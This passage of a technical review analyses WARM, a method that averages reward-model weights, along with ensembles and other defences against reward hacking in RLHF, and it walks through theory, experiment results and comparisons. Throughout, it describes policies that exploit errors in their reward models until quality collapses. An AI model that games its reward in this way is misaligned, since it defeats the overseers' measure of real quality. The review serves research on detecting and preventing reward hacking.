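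The difference could also matter in RL. In the earlier example, a reward model overrates an answer by 3c (c is the strength of the KL penalty), and the optimal policy produces it about twenty times too often. Suppose the error comes from a feature that only one of six reward models learned. Under the simplified model, an ensemble overrates the answer by 0.5c, and the policy produces it about 1.6 times as often as it should. A weight average overrates it by 0.08c, and the policy produces it about 9% more often than it should.

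Ramé and colleagues add that a network with L layers would weight a feature by p to the power L. In the conference version, they note that this requires similar assumptions at every layer and leave weaker ones to future work. The extension is implausible if taken literally, because with 24 layers, even a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only 8% of its weight. Real language models also have connections that carry information past individual layers, so a feature doesn't have to pass a separate AND at every layer.

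### What Lin and colleagues' theory adds

Lin and colleagues built their model to explain something slightly different, and their conclusion partly conflicts with WARM's. They divide features into valid ones, which indicate the right class everywhere, and spurious ones, which indicate it in the training data but may not elsewhere. Much of their theory is about ensembles. They found that ensembles benefit from using many different spurious features, because each one then has less influence and they are unlikely to all mislead in the same way.

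An ensemble can be right even when both of its models are wrong. In one example, two classifiers classify a photograph of a brown dog on grass. The first relies on shape and background, and scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The second relies on shape and fur, and scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Their average is 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the ensemble correctly picks the dog. In a more formal version, each model learns two valid and three spurious features, with no overlap between the models. If each spurious feature has a 90% chance of becoming random on new data, a single model is right 91.9% of the time and the ensemble 97.3%.

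An experiment with handwritten digits supports the argument for ensembles. Lin and colleagues added 32 colored patches to each image, and each patch's color matched the digit in training but often did not in testing. When the patches were wrong 70% of the time, two individual networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. With only one misleading color feature, the ensemble barely helped because both networks had learned it.

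Lin and colleagues also compare ensembles with weight averages of two models. If the models share no features, the ensemble and the weight average predict the same class. A shared feature counts twice as much as an unshared one in the ensemble and four times as much in the weight average. The factor of four matches the (k/M)² rule for M = 2. WARM's theory is therefore close to a special case of theirs, extended to many runs. Ramé and colleagues first described Lin and colleagues' work as mostly about ensembles, and later wrote that the WARM analysis clarifies and simplifies it.

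The extra weight on shared features helps only if those features are valid. Lin and colleagues give a formula for scoring each method, and a higher score means higher OOD accuracy. The table shows the scores for two models that each learn 5 valid and 20 spurious features, again with a 90% chance that a spurious feature becomes random. A single model scores 1.57.

| What the two models share | ENS score | WA score |
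|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| All 5 valid features | 2.21 | 3.79 |
| 10 of the spurious features | 1.81 | 1.19 |

Weight averaging is clearly better than averaging predictions when the models share valid features, but when they share spurious ones, it does worse than the ensemble and even worse than a single model. According to the theory, then, weight averages are more robust only if the features that training runs agree on tend to be valid, which depends on the data and has to be checked.

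### Which assumptions matter most

WARM's explanation assumes that each run learns features independently, but the runs share a pre-trained network, a final layer and a set of labels, including the bad ones. Suppose that whether one run learns a feature has a correlation of ρ with whether another does. The expected weight under WA then approaches p² + ρp(1 − p) as M grows. With ρ = 0.5, the ratio in the earlier example stays below about 15.5 to 1 however many models a developer averages, which is the ratio that two independent runs would give.

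The assumption that a network either learns a feature or misses it is also too strong. Reward models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly use the same features at slightly different strengths. Suppose one run has a feature at strength 1.1 in both layers and the other has it at 0.9. The ensemble then has the feature at 1.01, the mean of 1.1² and 0.9², and the weight average has it at 1.00. This 1% difference is much closer to the small OOD gap in the experiment than the ratio of 81 to 1 is.

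Third, the features are assumed to be orthogonal, so one run's second layer does not respond to any feature that only another run learned. But real features overlap. For example, a longer summary usually contains more facts, so a run that learned to reward length will respond somewhat to a feature that another run uses to count facts. The weight average then keeps more of both features than the p² rule predicts.

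Even where the assumptions hold, a rarely learned feature may be worth keeping. Suppose every run learns to reward length, and one run in five also learns to check whether a summary is faithful to the original post. An ensemble gives faithfulness a fifth of the weight of length, while a large weight average gives it only a twenty-fifth. If the check is subtle and hard to learn, averaging weights suppresses the feature a developer most wants to keep.

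Ramé and colleagues connect their result to research on invariance, where methods select features that predict the label in every environment, on the grounds that such features are more likely to be causal. The analogy is limited because invariance methods compare environments in which the misleading correlations differ, such as photographs from different places, while WARM's runs are all trained on data with the same correlations. A feature can be present in every run just because it is easy to learn, and averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share.

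Differences in scale between runs can also cause problems. Lin and colleagues show that a much more confident model dominates a weight average. In their example, once one model's scores are more than five times as large as the other's, accuracy falls by over 3 points at the 90% setting used above. Reward models have no natural scale, and WARM's learning rates differ by a factor of up to ten, so some runs could produce larger rewards than others. A developer using an ensemble can rescale each model's scores before averaging them. A weight average doesn't allow this directly, although Lin and colleagues found that shrinking the more confident model's weights helped considerably.

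### Would a smoother reward make RL more stable?

Ramé and colleagues also argue that weight averaging should make RL more stable. A reward model that relies on run-specific details can change its score sharply when the policy changes a few words of its answer. If a detail adds s points to the score in one of six runs, adding or removing it changes the ensemble's score by s/6 and the weight average's by s/36. The weight average is therefore smoother, so similar answers get similar rewards.

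The formal version of smoothness is the Lipschitz condition. A reward satisfies it with constant K if

|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| ≤ K · distance(y, y′)

for any two answers y and y′ to the same prompt. Ramé and colleagues cite work by Blondé and colleagues, who argued that RL needs this property locally to perform well. Sharp jumps in reward are hard to learn, and an error in one place can lead to further errors as training continues. In WARM's setup, the value model has to predict the reward that a policy will earn, and jumps would make its predictions less accurate and the policy's updates noisier.

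This argument is plausible, but Ramé and colleagues support it with reasoning and citations and don't measure smoothness. The cited work is also about a different problem, in which an agent learns by imitating demonstrations and its reward function changes during training, whereas WARM's reward model stays fixed. One could test the argument directly by making small changes to summaries, such as replacing words with synonyms, and comparing how much the rewards from a weight average and an ensemble change.

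Such a test would have to put both rewards on the same scale first. In the two-layer model, squaring p makes nearly every feature's weight smaller, so a weight average gives smaller rewards overall. Halving every reward also halves K, without changing how the model ranks answers. It would also double the effect of a KL penalty of fixed strength c relative to the reward, which would keep the policy closer to the SFT model. Some of the apparent stability could come from the smaller scale alone.

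## How much reward hacking did WARM prevent in its own experiments?

In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, averaging reward models delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it. WARM's policies produced better summaries than policies trained on a single reward model, and kept doing so for longer, but the quality of their summaries still collapsed eventually. These results all come from the Reddit summarization task, with PaLM-XXS reward models, PaLM-XS policies and preference labels from a prompted PaLM-L.

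### Two judges of summary quality

Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't optimizing, and the researchers used two. One was a control reward model, a PaLM-XS network that scores summaries one at a time. It is larger than the proxy reward models and was pre-trained separately. It ranked 80.1% of the 92,000 OOD pairs correctly, compared with about 76% for the proxies.

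The other judge was PaLM-L itself, which compared two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers prompted it to reason before answering and showed it every pair in both orders to offset any bias toward the summary that came first. They call its choices the oracle preference.

PaLM-L is an independent judge only in a limited sense. The policy never trains directly on its ratings, but the proxy reward models learned from its labels. If PaLM-L overrates confident wording, the proxies can learn the same bias, the policy can exploit it, and PaLM-L will rate the result as an improvement. The oracle preference can therefore expose mistakes the proxies made in learning PaLM-L's preferences, but not mistakes in the preferences themselves. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that human judgments would have been ideal, but they chose PaLM-L because it is cheaper and because earlier work found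 that it performs about as well as human labelers.

### Picking the best of many summaries

The simplest test was best-of-N sampling. A PaLM SFT model wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5 SFT model, which has a different architecture, wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring summary for each post. WARM's picks scored higher on the control reward than those of the two best single reward models and those of an ensemble of the two. Averaging six models worked better than averaging two.

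PaLM-L preferred WARM's picks to a random summary from the SFT model in up to 92.5% of comparisons. Most of that margin comes from choosing among many summaries, since every reward model in this test won at least about three quarters of its comparisons. On the T5 summaries, best-of-1000 raised the control reward from about 3 to about 7. Using WARM instead of the most accurate single model added at most about 0.35. In PaLM-L's direct comparisons with WARM (M = 6), the other reward models' picks won roughly 38% to 50% of the time.

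WARM's lead was larger when the reward models trained on data with 25% of the labels swapped. It reached about 0.6 points on the T5 summaries, compared with 0.35 for clean labels, and about 0.25 on the PaLM summaries, compared with 0.14. This fits the idea that averaging weights removes some of what each run memorized.

These tests show that WARM is better at choosing outputs, but they are weak evidence about reward hacking, because there was hardly any to prevent. In the test with clean labels, the T5 picks kept improving up to N = 1000. Ramé and colleagues note that best-of-N allows less reward hacking than RL.

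### Training a policy with RL

During RL, the policies hacked their reward models. The control reward rose at first, then collapsed as the policy moved away from the SFT model. With WARM as the proxy, the control reward climbed higher and collapsed later. Policies trained on the ensemble of two reward models started hacking early, and their control reward stayed well below what WARM reached with the same two models.

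The table shows the conditions of the RL runs. The numbers are approximate because they come from the axes of the published plots. Each row covers all the reward models in one plot, averaged or not.

| Preference labels | KL penalty c | Training steps | Highest KL (nats) | Range of control reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 17,500 | 700 | 2 to 10 |
| Clean (main experiment) | 0.003 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 3 to 11 |
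| Clean | 0.001 | 8,000 | 2,000 | −7.5 to 10 |
| 25% swapped | 0.01 | 10,000 | 175 | 4 to 7 |

These KL values are enormous next to the 5.9 nats of best-of-1000, although Gao and colleagues warned against comparing KL across the two methods.

WARM also did better than the alternatives when labels were swapped, but it didn't fully offset the harm from the swaps. At the same penalty of 0.01, the best control reward was about 7 with swapped labels and about 10 with clean ones. The clean runs lasted longer, which may account for part of the difference.

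The study's two headline figures come from PaLM-L's judgments in the main experiment. After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with WARM (M = 6) beat the SFT model in 99.8% of comparisons. That was the highest win rate of any policy, but every RL policy beat the SFT model, so the figure is weak evidence for averaging. The 79.4% win rate in the paper's abstract is more informative because it compares the same M = 6 policy with a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the most accurate single reward model.

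Under the Bradley-Terry model, the M = 6 policy's 99.8% win rate against the SFT model corresponds to a gap of 6.2 reward points, and its 79.4% win rate against the single-model policy corresponds to 1.35 points. If these gaps add up, the single-model policy would beat the SFT model about 99.2% of the time. On this rough calculation, averaging accounts for about a fifth of the M = 6 policy's improvement over the SFT model, and ordinary RL accounts for the rest.

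The choice of checkpoints probably also favors the M = 6 policy a little. Its checkpoint was the one that did best against the SFT model according to PaLM-L, and PaLM-L then judged it against the single-model policy. Comparing each policy near its best is still reasonable, since the runs peak at different times. Ramé and colleagues also compared the two kinds of policy at equal numbers of steps, from 2,000 to 6,000, under all three penalties. Judging by the axis of that plot, the M = 6 policy's win rate ranged from about 20% to about 80%, so the single-model policy was clearly ahead at some points in training.

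Averaging all ten reward models delayed the collapse further without raising the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four extra models kept the peak from rising because they were less accurate individually. Another possible reason is that, in the simplified two-layer model, going from six runs to ten barely lowers the weight of a rarely learned feature. A later collapse still helps a developer, who has to decide when to stop training, possibly without a reliable judge.

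### Why WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty

Ramé and colleagues trained policies on WARM (M = 6) and on the best single reward model at each of the three penalties in the table. A strong penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model but risked stopping it from learning enough. The policy drifted furthest under a weak penalty, and at c = 0.001 the control reward of at least one policy fell to about −7.5, far below the 3 or 4 that an SFT model's summaries typically score.

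The best value of c was lower for WARM than for the single reward model. Ramé and colleagues explain that WARM stays reliable farther from the SFT model, so its policy can keep improving at KL values where a policy trained on a single reward model is already hacking. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty works much like early stopping, since a developer has to stop sooner when the reward model is worse.

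Part of the effect could also arise because weight-averaged rewards are probably smaller in scale. If WARM's rewards were two thirds as large as a single model's, its best c would be two thirds as large too, even if WARM were no more reliable. Three settings, each about three times the next, are too widely spaced to distinguish the two explanations.

The plots of control reward against KL are better evidence. Rescaling the reward moves the policy along its curve without raising the curve, so it can't explain why WARM's curves were higher than those of the single models and rose as M, the number of averaged models, increased.

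### How far the comparison goes

Ramé and colleagues ran the ensemble only with M = 2, because larger ensembles took too much computation. The fair comparison is therefore with WARM at M = 2, which averages the same two networks. WARM did better in both best-of-N and RL. Its larger lead with six or ten models reflects both a different way of averaging and more models to average. The experiments can't rule out that an ensemble of six would have closed much of the gap.

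*WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models* doesn't report repeating the RL runs with different random seeds. RL results can vary a lot between seeds, so the gap between any two curves may be partly due to chance. Luck is unlikely to explain WARM's whole advantage, though, because the ordering was consistent across clean labels, swapped labels and several penalties.

In one smaller experiment, the control model labeled the training pairs, as the gold model did in the study by Gao and colleagues, and then scored the best-of-N picks. WARM again beat the ensemble and the single models, but its lead over the best single model was at most about 0.125 points, compared with 0.35 when PaLM-L supplied the labels. Ramé and colleagues observed that the new labels changed how much the runs differed, which may be why the lead shrank. They report no RL results for this setup.

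The study covers a single task, and the proxies, the control model and the labeler all belong to the PaLM family. Models from one family could make the same errors, and a policy that exploited those errors would score well with all of them. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), by a different group, tested WARM on preference data with a built-in bias and reports that the policy's bias grew in that test too.

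### How can so little accuracy make such a difference?

On the OOD pairs, WARM was less than one percentage point more accurate than the single reward models. But PaLM-L rated summaries from the policy trained with WARM better than those from a policy trained with a single reward model almost four times out of five. These results are compatible because accuracy counts every pair equally, while RL pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

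Suppose that one in a thousand of the SFT model's summaries contains a trick that makes the reward model overrate it by 10c, and that all other summaries get about the same score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such a summary, so correcting the error can raise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The optimal policy, however, multiplies the odds of these summaries by e^10, or about 22,000, and uses the trick in 96% of its summaries. If averaging halves the error to 5c, the share drops to 13%.

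The example also suggests why averaging delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. With the main experiment's c of 0.003, an error of 10c is only 0.03 reward points. A real training run stops well short of the optimal policy, but as it moves closer, even the smaller errors that remain after averaging become worth exploiting.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of a policy optimized with it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, a common RL algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

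Accuracy may be least useful for predicting results after RL when reward models have similar accuracy, as they did in the WARM experiments. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning and whose accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 73% to 76%. The correlation between their accuracy and the results after RL was only 0.37. It was 0.95 for a score based on both accuracy and a check of the reasoning behind each verdict.

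How well accuracy predicts a policy's performance also depends on the test pairs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared policies trained on 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' performance, while accuracy on a benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. Wen and colleagues found that, for PPO, the most informative pairs matched a top-ranked answer with a mid-ranked one. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy towards highly ranked answers, where the reward model's mistakes matter most. WARM's OOD accuracy averages over summaries of all kinds, so it could easily hide an improvement on the top-ranked ones.

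In Ramé and colleagues' best-of-N results, the second most accurate single reward model picked better T5 summaries than the most accurate one.

A large difference in accuracy can also have little effect on the policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that PPO produced similarly good policies from reward models whose benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had trained on different kinds of prompts. A gain of less than one point in accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of WARM's effect in either direction.

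### Does reward variance explain WARM's advantage?

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify reward variance as another property that accuracy doesn't capture. It measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers a policy is likely to write. RL algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO learn from differences in reward, so if all the likely answers get almost the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3), so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

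An experiment tested the theory using a large reward model as the true reward and five proxies trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. A sixth proxy compressed the true rewards, so it ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the sixth proxy than with proxies that ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly.

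Across all the reward models, including the true reward, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Accuracy on other models' answers had a correlation of −0.51 with that gain. This correlation is negative partly because of the deliberately compressed model, and Razin and colleagues caution that the negative relationship does not hold in general. A simple average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

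These results make it less surprising that accuracy failed to predict WARM's benefit, but they don't explain the benefit, because they mainly concern how quickly a policy improves early in training and WARM's advantage appears later. In longer runs, which reach that later phase, Razin and colleagues found that the true reward levels off sooner when a policy is trained on a proxy than when it is trained on the true reward itself, and may then fall because of reward hacking.

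Their accuracy findings are more relevant there. Proxies tended to cause reward hacking when they were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own. The OOD pairs in the WARM study do include summaries from RL-trained policies, but Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, so the point is not settled.

Averaging might lower reward variance, because scores specific to one run partly cancel out. That would slow the policy's early progress, which could explain why the single-model policy was sometimes ahead at the same step. It would also delay the collapse on a plot against training steps without making the reward model more reliable. The curves against KL are less affected, which is another reason to give them more weight. Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles could instead raise reward variance, since one reward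 model may separate answers that another scores alike. Neither they nor the WARM team measured the reward variance of a weight average.

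## How does WARM compare with prediction ensembles and other reward-model defenses?

The WARM experiments compared weight averaging with a prediction ensemble that only averaged two reward models' scores. A developer can also use an ensemble more cautiously, by lowering the reward where the models' scores disagree. A weight-averaged model produces a single score, so it doesn't show where the original models disagree.

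### Combining several scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores r₁ to r_M that M reward models give the same answer:

- Mean: r_mean = (r₁ + … + r_M) / M
- Worst case: r_min = the lowest of r₁, …, r_M
- Uncertainty-weighted: r_mean − λ · [(r₁ − r_mean)² + … + (r_M − r_mean)²] / M

The term after λ is the variance of the scores, and λ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the reward.

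Suppose some of six reward models overrate an answer by 3 points and the rest score it correctly. The table shows how much the combined reward overrates the answer when λ is 0.5, which worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-N sampling. The last column assumes the simplified two-layer network, in which weight averaging squares the share of runs that learned a feature.

| Models with the error | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted | Weight average |
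|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 5 of 6 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 6 of 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The worst-case rule removes the error as long as one of the six models scores the answer correctly. Weight averaging does almost as well when few models make the error, but much worse when most of them do. No method helps when all six make the same mistake.

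The worst-case rule can also undervalue good answers, because it uses only the lowest score. If five models reward a summary for being faithful to the original post and the sixth does not, the summary gets no credit for being faithful.

The conservative rules also need scores that are comparable across models. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance, so λ has to suit the scale of the rewards. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested a rule that instead subtracts the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the rewards. They also note that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves each reward model's scores for a prompt free to shift by a constant, so the lowest score may come from whichever model has the lowest constant. To prevent this, they added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. A developer using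 WARM can skip this step, since there is only one score.

### How well conservative ensembles worked

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with openly available models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on these labels, using the same settings but different random seeds, and optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The proxies in the main results had 44 million parameters. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

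The best-of-N experiments went up to N = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats of KL. The ensembles improved the final true reward over the average result from a single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing true reward. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse. The conservative rules still helped when the proxy reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so the benefit wasn't limited to tiny reward models.

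These results make WARM's advantage over the ensemble baseline less impressive, because Ramé and colleagues compared it with the mean rule, the only one of the three ensemble rules that overoptimized in best-of-N under label noise. WARM might still beat a worst-case or uncertainty-weighted ensemble, but they didn't test that.

However, most of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs stayed within 150 nats of the initial policy, while some of the WARM runs went past 1,000. The two studies used different tasks and models, so these distances are only roughly comparable, but an ensemble that prevents reward hacking at 150 nats might not prevent it at 1,000.

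### Why reward models from one pre-training run share errors

The table of rules suggests that an ensemble's value depends mostly on how often its members make the same mistake. To study this, Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and size.

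The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one model picked the best of several answers and the others scored its pick. Models from other pre-training runs scored the pick significantly lower than models from the same run did, and this gap persisted at larger sizes. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than half the time.

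As RL training went on, the reward models disagreed more and more about how to rank the policy's answers, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Models from different pre-training runs disagreed most.

Many different reward models fit the preference data equally well but behave differently on unfamiliar answers, a problem Eisenstein and colleagues call underspecification. Pre-training seems to influence which of these models a fine-tuning run produces, so runs that start from the same pre-trained model tend to make the same errors. These shared errors appear as covariance in the error formula for weight averages, and adding more runs can't remove them.

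The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. Ensembles whose members differed in their pre-training seed generalized better than those that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and both beat single reward models. The researchers judged the policies with a larger T5 reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The PaLM 2 judge matters because it had not seen the preference data, while the larger T5 model had trained on the same labels as the proxies and could share their errors.

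Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. For example, policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats because every reward model in the ensemble scored those formats too highly.

This conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Coste and colleagues, probably mainly because the labels differed. Coste and colleagues labeled their data with the same reward model they treated as the truth, and the errors they added were random label flips. Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels for summaries and dialogue, so their reward models could all learn the labelers' shared habits. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. They argue that measuring reward during a run, as Coste and colleagues did, may mean evaluating the policy before it has fully optimized the reward at that KL.

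The studies' results also conflict on the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it performed worse than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation, so developers can't assume that the most cautious rule is the best.

### One network or several

WARM can't average reward models from different pre-training runs, which are the ones with the most varied errors. A prediction ensemble can combine them, and can even mix architectures, but every member has to score every answer.

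Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured processing time for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. An ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds per batch, compared with 382 for a single reward model.

The extra computation matters less when the ensemble's members are small. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced a 1-billion-parameter reward model with an ensemble of three 410-million-parameter models. A training step took 7.48 seconds with the ensemble and 7.54 seconds with the single model. Scoring is only part of each step, which also includes generating the policy's answers and updating its weights.

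A developer with several pre-trained models could combine the two approaches by averaging the weights of the reward models fine-tuned from each one, then running the averaged models as an ensemble. With 25 reward models from five pre-training runs, as in the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, the developer would run five networks instead of 25. The developer could still measure disagreement between models from different pre-training runs, whose errors differ most.

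### Cheaper ensembles

Another way to save computation is to let the members share most of their weights. Fu and Xue describe two such designs from earlier work. One keeps a single network and gives it several final layers, or heads. If f(x, y) is the shared list of features and ωᵢ is head i, then the mean score is

(ω₁ · f + … + ω_M · f) / M = [(ω₁ + … + ω_M) / M] · f.

Averaging the predictions is therefore exactly the same as averaging the heads' weights. At run time, the extra heads are useful only for measuring disagreement. They can't correct an error in the features, because all the heads use the same features.

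The other design uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a network's large weight matrices and trains a small correction to each. For a d × d matrix, the correction is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix. With d = 2,048 and r = 8, LoRA trains about 33,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Each ensemble member has its own corrections, which can change the features as well as the final score. That may be why, according to Fu and Xue, an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of heads.

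LoRA saves more storage than running time. The ensemble members share one frozen network, but each member's corrections change the values passed between layers, so each has to process the answer separately. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) makes a similar objection and proposes AdvPO, which estimates uncertainty from one reward model. According to Ono and colleagues, AdvPO uses the reward model's last-layer features and needs access to that model's training data.

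Both cheaper designs start from one pre-trained network, so they keep the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Merging experts inside one reward model

UMM-RM, the method that Fu and Xue propose, also averages weights, but it trains only one reward model. It uses a mixture of experts, a type of network that contains several versions of its feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. The versions are called experts, and a small router chooses which of them handle each token. The method has four steps:

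1. Copy the feed-forward layers of the SFT model eight times. One copy becomes a shared expert that handles every token, and the router chooses among the other seven.
2. Train the whole network on preference data. For each token, the router picks m of the seven experts (2, 4 or 6 in the experiments). Given an input u, the layer computes α · FFN₀(u) + (1 − α) · Σ πₑ · FFNₑ(u), where FFN₀ is the shared expert and the router's weights πₑ add up to 1.
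3. Merge the experts' weights into one ordinary layer: Θ = α · Θ₀ + (1 − α) · Σ sₑ · Θₑ. The sₑ start out equal and are then tuned on 1,000 preference pairs, with everything else frozen.
4. Use the merged network as the proxy reward model.

Fu and Xue usually set α to 0.75, so the shared expert supplies three quarters of the merged weights and each of the other seven starts at 3.6%. Tuning can't have changed these shares much, because it ran for at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. If they used Adam, as they did to train the reward model, the numbers that determine the sₑ could move by only about 0.02 each. That would change any expert's share by a few percent of its value, so the merge is close to a fixed average.

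UMM-RM's experts are also less independent of each other than WARM's models. They train together on the same data in the same order and share the rest of the network. They differ because the router sends them different tokens. Separate WARM runs can memorize different bad labels, while UMM-RM's experts jointly fit the same ones. Fu and Xue accordingly describe the merge as an approximation inspired by ensembles and say its benefits aren't guaranteed.

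With the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, the gold reward of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model rose early and then collapsed. Policies trained on UMM-RM reached higher gold rewards, which also declined after peaking but stayed well above the ordinary policy's. Training UMM-RM took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for an ensemble of four. The merged network ran as fast as a single model.

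It is less clear that merging itself reduces reward hacking, because the effect depends on the settings. Fu and Xue also trained policies on the unmerged networks. With six experts per token, the unmerged version's gold reward generally kept rising throughout training, while the merged version's reached a higher peak but then declined. With four experts, the merged version improved sooner and stayed fairly stable. Merging does make the reward model faster, since the unmerged network took 2.4 times as long per batch.

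The choice of α also matters. At 0.1, the policy hacked its reward model late in training. This setting gives the shared expert 10% of the weight and the others about 13% each, which is close to the uniform average that WARM uses. This result doesn't test WARM, though, because the experts weren't separately trained reward models and α also affected their training.

### Who has tested WARM independently?

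Fu and Xue also trained TinyLlama policies on WARM, averaging three reward models trained with different learning rates. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps on AlpacaFarm, a collection of about 52,000 instructions for simulating human feedback, and scored the policies with a gold reward model based on LLaMA2-13B. The policies trained on UMM-RM with four or six experts generally had higher gold rewards than the policy trained on WARM.

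The UMM-RM paper gives WARM's result only as a curve and leaves it out of the comparisons of accuracy, win rate and resource use. It says that UMM-RM with two experts performed well overall against the mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted ensembles, but doesn't mention WARM there. This omission may mean that WARM did at least as well as the two-expert version, which would put it ahead of the ensembles, but without numbers that is little more than a guess.

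WARM probably wasn't at its best in this test. Fu and Xue averaged three models instead of six and mention neither linear probing nor selecting the most accurate runs. Their reward models were also too weak for averaging to help much. In a separate accuracy test, a single TinyLlama reward model ranked only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Another limitation is that the judge was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it would probably share any bias in the labels. Fu and Xue also used GPT-4.1 nano as a more independent judge for UMM-RM and the ensembles, but not for WARM. Under this judge, the six-expert UMM-RM had a small lead over the mean ensemble, winning 22.0% of comparisons, losing 17.6% and tying the rest. The four-expert version trailed the mean ensemble, winning 11.8% and losing 17.1%.

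*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* and *Alignment Tampering* also tested WARM. *Alignment Tampering* reports that bias grew, as one would expect when every averaged model learns from the same biased labels.

### Defenses built on a single reward model

Other recent papers that discuss WARM or ensembles propose changing the reward model itself. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe WARM as a way to make reward models more robust, but argue that existing methods do not directly stop a reward model from learning irrelevant features. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short internal summary. Training encourages the summary to predict human preferences and penalizes it for retaining other information about the answer.

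InfoRM also provides the kind of warning that a weight average lacks. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers lie far from the SFT model's answers in this compressed space. They measure the distance as

√[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where z is the answer's internal summary, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the summaries for the SFT model's answers. A deviation counts for more in directions where ordinary answers vary little. The method can penalize this distance during RL, and the share of answers flagged as outliers can help a developer decide when to stop training.

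*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites WARM among the ensemble methods that require training and maintaining several large models. WARM does require training several models, but only a single network remains afterwards. The paper's experiments compare its own method, BNRM, with a prediction ensemble, not with WARM.

BNRM computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, where neither the features nor the weights can be negative. Training pushes most of these values towards zero, so the reward depends on a small set of features. On a test set where the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length was 0.49 for a standard reward model and 0.12 for BNRM. With a 2-billion-parameter base model and 40,000 training examples, accuracy on held-out preference pairs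 was 68.8% for a single standard model, 69.9% for the ensemble and 74.2% for BNRM.

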